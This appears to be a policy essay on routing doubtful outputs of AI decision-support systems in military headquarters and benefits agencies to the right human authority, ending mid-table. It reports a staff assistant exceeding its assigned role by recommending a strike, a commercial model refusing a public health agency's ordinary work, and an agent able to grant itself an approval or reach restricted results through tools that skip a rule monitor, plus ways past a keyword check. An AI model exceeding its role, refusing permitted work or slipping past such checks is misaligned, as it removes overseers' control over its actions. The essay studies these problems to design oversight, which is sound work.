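All three checks could apply to the order that reserves targets next to hospitals. A place check would measure the distance from the compound to each hospital on a list. A time check would look for the senior commander's approval earlier in the log, and a text check would search recent reports for a clinic missing from the list. The benefits rule needs only a time check, which compares the date of the notice with the date payments would stop.

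Whoever writes these checks has to settle points that the rule left open. An order may use the words "adjoining a hospital", but the software needs a distance in metres. A programmer who chooses 50 metres has in effect decided which strikes reach the senior commander. The officer who issued the order should make that choice, with legal advice. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the distances and time limits in their tests are adjustable settings and not validated doctrine.

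When the agent proposes an action, the monitor first tries it out on a copy of its model of the world and runs the checks there. The real action goes ahead only if the result is acceptable, so a refused action changes nothing. Each check returns one of four verdicts, and the monitor has two settings for dealing with them:

| Verdict | Default setting | Precautionary setting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Action proceeds | Action proceeds |
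| Presumably satisfied | Action proceeds | Action proceeds |
| Presumably violated | Operator decides | Monitor refuses |
| Violated | Monitor refuses | Monitor refuses |

The word "presumably" means the verdict came from a fallible method. If a record is officially marked as medical data, the monitor can treat that classification as certain. If an unmarked record contains words typical of a casualty report, the monitor can treat it only as presumably medical. In the tests, the monitor detected such words with a fixed keyword list that had no measured error rate, so nobody could compare its verdicts with an escalation threshold. A calibrated classifier could replace the list without changes to the rest of the system. When the checks disagree, the most serious verdict applies.

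By default, the system escalates a presumed violation to a person and blocks a definite one. This suits legal rules but suits doctrine poorly, because a commander may have good reason to accept even a definite departure from doctrine. A definite breach of the rules of engagement may also warrant a request for permission. A headquarters would therefore do better to choose a setting for each rule than one for the whole system. Each refusal does at least identify the rule and the evidence behind it, so the operator can tell whose permission is missing.

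### A violation that no single step reveals

A medical aircraft that displays a protective emblem must not carry anything outside its medical function. If it does, it loses the protection that the emblem claims, and continuing to display the emblem is improper use. Kekatos and colleagues built their main example around this rule. An agent that arranges medical evacuations takes four steps:

1. It requests the protective marking for an aircraft, and receives it.
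2. It plans a route across the forward line, which a protected flight may lawfully cross.
3. It amends the manifest. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the narrative below it mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

A reviewer who saw only one of these steps would probably approve it. To spot the breach, a reviewer must have read the narrative and know that the aircraft still has its marking and is about to leave friendly airspace. The monitor combines these facts and refuses the fourth step.

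The place check is unusual in this refusal because it determines only whether the rule applies. The time and text checks then determine whether there is a breach. Crossing the line is lawful, so a place check that returned "violated" at every crossing would ground legitimate medical flights. The operator's report lists the aircraft's position as the condition that brought the rule into force.

People still have to settle part of the legal question. Whether the flight would amount to perfidy, which means abusing protected status to betray an enemy's trust, depends on intent, which the monitor cannot establish. The word "ammunition" does not prove a breach either, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lets medical aircraft carry small arms and ammunition taken from the wounded on board and not yet handed over. A keyword list cannot distinguish a wounded soldier's magazine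 from a crate of shells, but an officer can find out which it is by telephoning the loading crew.

### Results in simulation

The researchers wrote nine sequences of actions that broke a rule and nine that complied, all for medical evacuation. Without a monitor, all nine rule-breaking sequences reached the forbidden result. With only one kind of check, seven still did, and with the best pair of checks, three did. With all three kinds, the precautionary setting stopped all nine, while the default setting stopped eight and sent the ninth to the operator. The study counts the ninth as a failure to prevent the violation, although sending it to the operator is the intended result in an escalation path, provided the operator decides well. Neither setting refused a compliant sequence.

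A simpler control that judged each action on its own did much worse. It missed six of the nine violations and refused three of the nine compliant sequences, partly because it did not account for an official's earlier approval of a release. A control of this kind would send staff many needless cases and still miss most violations.

The researchers also generated 400 varied sequences. The full monitor made no mistakes on these, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1.8%. But the sequences were all variations on the same seven basic patterns, so the result is little evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar kinds of violations. A parallel set of tests on supply convoys gave the same results. The researchers had designed those tests to mirror the medical ones, so the results show that the method can be applied in another field but do not confirm the error rates.

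In another 400 simulated evacuations, a scripted planner that was not programmed with the release rules sent casualty records to medical facilities. The monitor reduced the share of runs with a rule violation from 77% to zero, but it also reduced deliveries from 100% to 85%. In about four-fifths of the runs with a refusal, the planner chose another facility or obtained the missing approval. It abandoned the other 60 runs because it could not reach any permitted facility. In a real headquarters, some of those 60 cases might justify asking someone who can authorise an exception, since the receiving doctors would otherwise have no record of the patient.

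A much smaller test replaced the script with a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B. No monitored run broke a rule, but the monitor refused an average of 4.6 actions in ordinary runs, compared with 2.4 in runs where the researchers had planted a hostile instruction. The model could plan around these refusals, but if each one had gone to an officer, most would have come from runs with no hostile instruction. These figures are only a rough guide because the test used one small model and twelve runs per condition.

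The researchers wrote both the rules and the tests, which favours the method. Anyone who describes ammunition in words outside the keyword list can get past the text check. Only the time checks ran on an established engine built by others. Nobody has tried the system in a live headquarters. The monitor covers only what an agent must not do, and cannot yet express a duty to be met in the future, such as getting a casualty to a surgeon. It would therefore not detect an agent that broke the rules by doing nothing.

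The researchers found two faults in their own system that matter for any escalation path. Some of the agent's tools could produce a restricted result without passing through the relevant check, and the agent could give itself an approval that the rule required from someone else. The researchers corrected both faults, and the monitor now accepts an approval only if the log attributes it to someone other than the agent. The written rules had been correct, so a headquarters that adopts such a monitor has to test every tool that can produce a restricted result, and repeat the test whenever it adds one.

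### Limits on the assigned role

The assigned role limits a system in four ways, and a system can exceed any one of these limits while staying within the others:

| Limit | The staff assistant exceeds it by | The benefits software exceeds it by |
|---|---|---|
| Task | drafting a supply plan | checking claimants' tax returns |
| Data | reading soldiers' medical files | reading claimants' social media |
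| Tool | adding the compound to the target list itself | stopping a payment itself |
| Kind of conclusion | judging that a strike would be lawful | judging that a claimant meant to deceive |

Limits on data and tools are the easiest to enforce, because an administrator can withhold access. They also determine whether a system is really decision support. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a system able to open a channel for releasing data is not really advisory, even if it is officially described that way. If the staff assistant can edit the target list, an instruction to "only advise" does not prevent it from doing so.

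Tasks are harder to control because users can type any request. The software can compare each request with a list of approved tasks and send unclear ones to a supervisor. Conclusions are even harder to control because a model can add one to its output without extra permission. Wei and Shu want the state to control which kinds of output may inform which operational actions, which requires a command to distinguish between those kinds.

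Suppose an officer asks an AI staff assistant to summarise six months of reports on a compound, and its role allows it only to describe them. The draft begins with a description, "Four reports describe men unloading crates in March." It continues with an interpretation, "This pattern is consistent with weapons storage." It ends by recommending a target and a time, "The compound is now a priority, and the best opportunity is before Thursday." A search for words like "recommend" or "should" would miss this recommendation because the draft uses none of them.

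A fixed form could have separate fields for what the sources report, where they disagree and what remains unknown, and no field for action. A reviewer could then quickly spot any sentence about timing or priority, because it would be out of place. But the summary could still steer the reader by omission. If the assistant leaves out the only report of a clinic, the officer may conclude that a strike is the obvious next step, even if every sentence is within the assistant's role. A reviewer would have to compare the summary with the sources to find the omission.

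The reviewer should take the recommendation out of the summary before it circulates and refer it to someone with authority over targets, who can decide whether to look into it, because there may be an opportunity before Thursday. The recommendation is also evidence that the assistant exceeds its role. If officers find such recommendations useful, the command can widen the role after testing the assistant on that kind of conclusion, but should not let it widen just because nobody objected.

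### When the model refuses or objects

A model may decline a task, or complete it and add an objection. In an escalation path, both are contested outputs because the user wants the work done and the model's response suggests that something is wrong with it. The response may reflect a real legal problem, or the model may have misclassified legitimate work as harmful. Staff can examine the response only if they know about it. In the mission-analysis tests described earlier, content filters cut off briefs without a message, so there was nothing to escalate.

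A model's refusal has no legal force. Soldiers have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order and can be punished for carrying one out, but a model has no such duty and cannot be held accountable for its choice. A command is therefore free to overrule the model, in practice by giving the task to staff or another model, supplying missing context, or asking the supplier for a more suitable version.

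The 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, show a conflict with a system's assigned role. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or was dissatisfied with the solution.

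Who can overrule a refusal should depend on what the refusal concerns. If the task is plainly lawful and within the system's role, the user's supervisor can reassign it. If the model has raised a possible breach of law, the question should go to a lawyer. If the refusal concerns a power that the orders reserve to a commander, the question should go to that commander. A user who keeps rewording a request until the model complies has overruled the refusal without asking anyone. It is reasonable for a user to add true and relevant context, but not to disguise the purpose of the task.

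Wei and Shu would go further and have the state control the refusal logic. They argue that a supplier's built-in restrictions can shape a commander's options, and that the user may be unable to reconstruct why a model refused. They also want a replacement ready for when a model is unavailable or restricted. That would keep work moving, but it also tempts users to try models until one raises no objection. If the original refusal stays attached to the task, the reviewer at least learns that one system declined it.

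### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute over who may limit the military's use of an AI model led to a lawsuit. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding it to GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January memorandum then required an "any lawful use" clause in all Pentagon AI contracts.

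On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

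Anthropic defended its limits on Claude's use partly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company believed that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. The company also described them as essential to its founding purpose.

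The government argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them "in real time" for permission to make an exception. According to Lawfare, the government also worried that Anthropic might have built undisclosed guardrails into its products. Of these concerns, the last bears most directly on refusals, because a model trained to refuse a task could interrupt an operation even if the contract allowed that task.

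Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two contractual limits. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. An officer who used Claude for a forbidden kind of surveillance might have received an ordinary answer with no warning, so the department would have needed its own trigger to detect such a use.

The courts reached different results under different statutes. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. The statute in that case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*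 explains that the statute before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, covers "any person". On 25 September, that court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. It concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even though the company has no access to the model afterwards.

The appeals court relied in part on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. If these were the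 refusals at the CDC, they came from a commercial model in a civilian agency and are weak evidence of how a version adapted for national security would behave in combat.

The case remains open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

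The rulings concern which suppliers the department may exclude. They do not settle who inside a command should decide what to do when a model declines a task, but they may affect how often models decline. If a company can lose contracts over refusals, suppliers have a reason to train models that refuse less. Staff would then face fewer pointless interruptions, but they would also get fewer warnings about work that should be reviewed.

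A supplier can inform these decisions without making them. A commander should have Anthropic's test results on where Claude fails before relying on it, much as he would want a manufacturer's data on a missile's failure rate. But a telephone call to the company during an operation, as Michael described it, would make the supplier the deciding authority on a military question and leave the commander waiting for an answer. The department could instead agree on the conditions for exceptions before deployment and have its own officials apply them. Under an "any lawful use" contract, it would also have to write its own limits on unreliable uses, because a lawful use can still be beyond what the model does well.

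## Choosing who must decide

An organisation that keeps suppliers out of its decisions must still choose which of its own people make them. The most senior person available is not always the best one to judge a doubtful output. A general is no better than a lieutenant at dating a photograph, and an agency head knows less about a shared bank account than the caseworker does. It is better to choose according to the kind of doubt the output raises and how serious and reversible a mistake would be.

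### A route for each kind of doubt

The person who examines an output needs knowledge suited to the kind of doubt, and the person who decides must be more senior when a mistake would be more serious. The person in the third column of the table can also make the decision if a mistake would do little harm and staff could easily undo it. The programme owner is the official responsible for the software and its settings.

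| Kind of doubt | Example | Who examines it | Who decides if a mistake would be grave or permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The newest image is three years old | Analyst or caseworker with better evidence | Commander, or a senior official in a civil agency |
| Law | A statute requires two weeks' notice | Lawyer | Commander or senior official, on a senior lawyer's advice; nobody may approve a breach |
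| Policy | Orders reserve targets beside hospitals | Commander or manager who applies the rule | Whoever issued the rule |
| Technical fault | The software omits dates from its reports | Programme owner | Programme owner halts the system; commander or agency head decides how work continues |
| Authority | The staff assistant recommends a time of attack | Supervisor who assigned the role | Senior official with power over every office involved |

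The old image of the compound raises a question of fact, so an analyst examines the evidence, but the commander decides because nobody can undo a strike. The shared bank account also raises a question of fact. A caseworker can settle it if the software recommends only a letter asking the claimant to explain. If the software recommends stopping her income, someone more senior should decide, because she could lose her home before anyone corrects a mistake.

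The same AI output can need a different deciding authority at each stage. If an AI system has flagged a compound as a possible target, a targeting officer may reasonably add it to the list of possible targets while an analyst looks for newer pictures, because staff can remove it as easily as they added it. This works only if the entry continues to record the doubt, since the commander may otherwise later mistake it for a settled one.

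Small decisions can also add up to a serious one. A caseworker can correct a single wrong letter, but a setting that sends 10,000 wrong letters affects more people than most decisions that reach the head of the agency. The programme owner should therefore refer a change of that size to someone more senior.

Many outputs raise several doubts at once, and the order in which people examine them matters. Technical faults come first, because a lawyer's advice about a hospital is no use if the software has put the hospital in the wrong place. Factual questions usually come before legal ones. Whether a building is a lawful target depends largely on how the enemy uses it, so the lawyer needs the analyst's findings first. People can escalate questions of authority at the same time as the others. If a user cannot tell what kind of doubt an output raises, a supervisor should decide where to send it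 and redirect it if that choice proves wrong.

An organisation must also state which decisions an official may not delegate. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains such a rule, though it covers contracts rather than AI outputs. An agency head who makes an exception for a supplier that has repeatedly breached the memorandum's policies must report the exception in writing "without designee". A headquarters could apply the same restriction to any decision to strike near a hospital.

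### How US forces check a target

US joint targeting doctrine already separates questions of fact from questions of law and policy. Intelligence staff lead the vetting of a proposed target, checking whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. The command with authority over the target validates it, with legal advice, by determining whether a strike would be lawful, serve the commander's objectives and comply with the rules of engagement.

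A target can pass one check and fail the other. Analysts may be certain that a compound holds weapons, and the lawyer may still object because of the hospital next door. Or the lawyer may find no legal objection to striking a weapons store, relying on an image that nobody has checked since the building became a clinic. Outdated data reportedly led US forces to strike a girls' school in Iran that they had labelled as a military facility. If a staff assistant reports "target approved" without naming the check, readers cannot tell which one the target passed.

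A collateral damage estimate helps determine which commander must decide on a strike. Before the strike, staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and civilian buildings, in steps of increasing detail. The orders for an operation set how much expected harm each level of command may accept, and a strike that exceeds one commander's limit goes to the next level up for a decision.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways describes a hypothetical strike in which a new estimate of collateral damage could quickly change who must decide. An analyst picks a target and asks the software for strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks again, this time only for options that use forces already on station. The available munition has a larger blast radius, and the software raises its estimate of collateral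 damage. In the memo, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added harm against the risk that the target escapes. But if the new estimate exceeds what that commander is allowed to accept, the decision moves up a level, with little time left to make it.

Software could immediately detect when a casualty estimate exceeds a commander's limit, because the comparison takes no judgement. The weak point is the estimate, which is itself an AI output here. If it is too low, the decision to strike stays with a junior commander and the software raises no alert. Suppose a commander may accept up to five civilian casualties, and the software expects four but gives a range of one to nine. A rule that uses the expected figure would leave the decision with that commander, while one that uses the top of the range would send it to a higher authority. Using the top of the range is safer and also gives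 staff a reason to narrow the range with better evidence.

The current doctrine may differ in detail from this account. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without releasing the new version, and that the latest public edition dates from 2018. The revision has more on limiting civilian harm and a new chapter on the future of targeting. That chapter anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

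Having AI initiate actions while a human monitors them would change what happens when an output reaches the wrong person. The action would go ahead unless somebody stopped it, whereas nothing happens until someone decides when a human initiates each action. Before the operation begins, a command would therefore have to settle who receives which outputs and what power each person has to halt an action.

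### Canada's four levels

In civil government, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties the authority to make a decision to the decision's impact. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about members of the public, so it would apply to a Canadian version of the benefits software but not to a headquarters choosing targets. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system on one of four levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with minor, brief and reversible effects, to Level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects.

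A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels. Systems with greater impact also need more senior approval to operate. The original 2019 directive required approval from the department's most senior official for Level III systems and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for Level IV systems.

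The Canadian scheme has two advantages over a general promise of human oversight. It names the approving office, and it requires the department to consider reversibility before the software reaches any claimant. But it assigns a level to the whole system, not to each output. Software that sends routine reminders might be rated Level I and still, in a rare case, tell a dying man that his benefit has ended. The department also answers the questionnaire about its own system and may prefer a level that requires less work. An agency would therefore still need the case-by-case route in the table above.

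### What Directive 3000.09 sends to senior officials

The best-known US rules on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also sort systems before use. They define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a class, such as every tank of a certain model.

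Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. The officials check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that a legal review is complete.

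Semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are exempt from this review. Some operator-supervised defensive weapons that target objects rather than people are also exempt, such as those that intercept a salvo of missiles aimed at a crewed ship. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Legislative text catalogued by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require the secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

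A substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can put it outside the scope that officials approved and requires a new review. The weapon therefore has an assigned role, as described in the previous section, and a named authority must decide on anything that exceeds it. But the directive does not require a command to ask anyone before moving the staff assistant from farm compounds to a crowded city or replacing its model.

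The Department of Defense also built an escalation trigger into the weapons' design. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. If it cannot reach the operator, it can still safely end the engagement.

How often senior officials have used their power is unclear. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon met the conditions, or the department had waived the review. A weapon classified as semi-autonomous never reaches the three officials, but Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement in 2026 on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive provides a working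 group that can advise a military service on whether its weapon needs the review.

Officials also describe the directive as stricter than it is. An Army colonel working on counter-drone systems said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". Five years later, a department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise when activating a weapon, well before it picks a target.

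### Why decision support falls outside it

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets and ranks courses of action, which now shapes many lethal decisions. Such software may determine which options a human sees before that human makes the final choice. In their view, policymakers have neglected it because they assume that a human who makes the final choice is still exercising judgement.

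The directive counts software that cues potential targets to an operator as a semi-autonomous function when it is part of a weapon. Oddly, it does not cover the same function in a staff assistant, even if the assistant's proposals lead to many more strikes. Extending the directive to decision support would subject the assistant to rules on testing, training and clear displays. It would still not require a senior official to approve the assistant, because semi-autonomous weapons do not go to senior review either.

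Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the Pentagon to go beyond an extension and designate a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting, and lawyers to review the software as a means or method of warfare.

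Making a named person accountable would close the gap between the analyst who saw the date of the image and the commander who did not, because that person would have reason to ask about it. A commander in that role would still need the analyst to check the facts and the lawyer to check the law. An analyst who repeats the lawyer's check takes up time and adds little, so reviewing each target at each stage could multiply the workload estimated earlier for the campaign in Iran unless each reviewer answers a different question.

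### Whether newer rules fill the gap

The Biden administration's framework for AI in national security, issued in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25, covered some uses of AI in decision support. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI had been rigorously tested and the trained personnel responsible for such estimates oversaw its use. It also barred intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs unless they carried sufficient warnings. These conditions applied to particular kinds of output, so they are closer to what an escalation path needs than rules on kinds of weapon.

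President Trump's NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, although NSPM-11 does not name it. In its place, the White House ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, which should follow the rules for civil agencies where appropriate. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording allows the update to cover decision support but does not require it to.

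The 90 days ended on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new directive. Before the deadline, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update could pose to US personnel, allies and partners. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if a revision shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators.

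NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable". Opinions differ on how much that adds. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, finds more continuity than change and thinks the language on accountability would be a meaningful step if officials took it seriously. Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, notes that the memorandum does not settle the question behind the Anthropic dispute of whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on use. Under the memorandum, someone in the chain of command must answer for the result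 of a doubtful output, but a captain in a headquarters could not use it to work out who.

Congress may go further than Directive 3000.09. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would forbid the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would cover the staff assistant, which the directive does not. The bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports of incidents with autonomous weapons. But it takes this vague phrase from the directive without defining it, so either a quick look by an analyst or signed approval from a general could count as appropriate.

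The shorter House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but would leave more to the department, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats take over the congressional committees on 3 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes, and a bill not passed by then would have to start again under new leaders.

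For now, a US command that wants a procedure for escalating doubtful outputs from decision-support software has to write its own. The directive does not prevent this.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers sometimes seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. An analyst may be confident that a compound holds weapons while a lawyer objects to striking it because there is a hospital next door, and both can be right. The lawyer's objection stops the strike as proposed, and further argument about whether the compound holds weapons will not change that. The chair of a review meeting should first ask each reviewer which question they are answering.

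When two analysts disagree about the same fact, nobody should average their estimates. If one gives an 80% chance of weapons and the other 20%, reporting 50% would give a figure neither believes and hide why they disagree. Only one of them may have seen the report of a clinic, for example. A senior analyst should find out the reason and order new imagery if that could resolve the disagreement. If they still disagree, the commander should receive both estimates with the reasons for each.

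A dispute between a commander and a lawyer needs to be referable to someone outside the commander's staff, because the lawyer works for the person whose plan is in question. US military law entitles a command's chief lawyer to communicate directly with the lawyer of a higher command. A disputed strike should wait in the meantime if waiting is safe. The rules on deadlines should determine whether it can wait and for how long.

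Programme owners and users may disagree about whether a system is working properly. The owner of the benefits software may say it works as designed, while caseworkers say it keeps flagging carers. If both are right, the fault is in the design, and the official responsible for how the agency treats claimants, not a technician, must decide whether the agency should accept it.

In its senior review of weapons, the Department of Defense requires all three officials to approve, so one refusal is apparently enough to stop a weapon. Any of them can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver, but only in cases of urgent military need. Requiring unanimity suits a decision that takes months and affects a whole class of weapons. A targeting cell that required it for every proposal might never finish its work, and members might hesitate to raise minor objections if they knew that any objection would block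 a strike. A better rule for targeting cells would let any reviewer escalate a case but give a veto only to those responsible for enforcing a legal limit.

Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone equipment has a useful procedure for disputes, although it covers equipment approvals, not AI outputs. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that every approval hurdle must have an owner, a deadline and an escalation route. Officials must record delays and denials that they cannot settle quickly and raise them to a higher level, and a rejected request must carry a signed explanation. These details may have changed, because Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

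According to ExecutiveGov's summary, only officials who refuse must sign an explanation. That makes approval the easier choice for a tired official, which may be the intention where drones are killing soldiers and the equipment has passed its tests. For contested AI outputs, whoever decides should give reasons for approving as well as for refusing.

### Outputs from an ally

The person best placed to check an ally's AI output may serve another government. Suppose a partner sends the headquarters a report stating with 85% confidence that the compound is a weapons store. The analyst does not know which images the partner's software used or whether anyone has checked its calibration in cities. The partner may refuse to release the sources.

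The questions then have to go to different countries. Doubts about the evidence go back to the partner through a liaison officer, who can ask for the date of the newest image even if the image is secret. Each country settles questions of law itself. Many US allies are bound by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, so a strike that one government's lawyers accept may be unlawful for another. Coalitions have long handled this by giving each nation a representative, informally called a red-card holder, who can keep that nation's forces out of a strike but cannot require the other nations to stop.

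If the partner will not answer, the analyst should treat the report as one source of unknown quality, whatever its stated confidence. A second ally's agreement may add nothing, because both reports could repeat a mistake from the same old image or from the same commercial model's reading of it. Staff should therefore ask each partner where a claim originated before counting it as support.

Under Directive 3000.09, sales and transfers of weapons to other countries go through existing foreign disclosure procedures, but the directive does not cover a target recommendation that one headquarters emails to another.

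### Whether another AI may settle the case

Organisations with long queues will want a second AI system to clear them, which is reasonable for some cases. If the benefits software flags a shared account, another program could check whether the agency already holds a document that makes the claimant responsible for her mother's money. This is easy to verify, and if the program wrongly clears the flag, a later check can raise it again.

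The gain depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. If 40 of 100 escalated outputs are wrong, a second system that catches 80% of errors would leave 8. But if 30 of the 40 errors come from an old image that misleads both systems in the same way, the second system would catch only 8 of the other 10, leaving 32 wrong outputs on which both systems agree. An agency therefore has to measure the second system's accuracy on escalated cases, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy, as it was for the stronger model in the programming test described earlier.

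A second AI system that checks the first one's outputs can escalate a case more safely than it can close one. If it mistakenly flags a conflicting report or a missing approval, a reviewer loses some time, but if it closes a case, a person might never look at the output again. A headquarters could let the second system raise cases, sort them and gather evidence for the reviewer, and let it close only those in which a mistake would be minor and reversible.

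The rules in force also support sending graver cases to a person rather than another AI. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which excludes programs. Directive 3000.09 defines an operator as a person, so a weapon that needs more operator input cannot get it from another AI. A Pentagon instruction on software, in effect since 8 September 2026, treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires human review and approval when the code changes functions critical to safety or security. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, automated tests written by AI must go through the same or similar review as tests written by people. By that logic, an AI's finding that another AI was right should also be checked.

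### Central offices and people on the spot

A central office can apply the same standard everywhere and notice a fault that appears once in each of twenty commands. It is also under less pressure to finish a particular operation. People on the spot can act sooner, and they know things that are not in any database, such as that a compound changed hands last spring.

Central review also needs staff. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI Division to hire ten people in 2023, but the division had filled only three posts by February 2026. The department has more than 300 AI projects in development, or over 100 for each of those three people. The division mainly helps teams understand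 the department's guidelines and was never meant to judge individual outputs, but its staffing shows how little central capacity there is for such work.

The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of the projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, but a central office cannot spot a pattern of faults across commands if nobody collects reports of them.

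Given these strengths, the central office should test systems, set the limits of their roles, and examine recurring faults. Local commanders and managers should decide individual cases within those limits and refer the rest upward. Local knowledge should count most on questions of fact and least on questions of law, because soldiers who have lost friends to fire from a compound may interpret the rules too loosely.

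The counter-drone memorandum also tries to reduce central work by reusing earlier approvals. ExecutiveGov reports that once one service or agency has cleared a component or a use, others facing the same threat must draw on its documentation instead of starting again. For AI outputs, a similar rule would keep several commands from separately reviewing the same software fault. Reusing a decision becomes risky when conditions differ. The local analyst is the person most likely to notice the difference, and so needs the power to reopen the question.

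## What happens until the authority answers

The person with the power to decide may be asleep, in another meeting or out of radio contact. An organisation should choose in advance a default action for the output until that person answers. Otherwise the outcome depends on a forgotten software setting or on whoever is in the greatest hurry.

### Four ways to treat an open case

| Default action | When it is right | What delay costs |
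|---|---|---|
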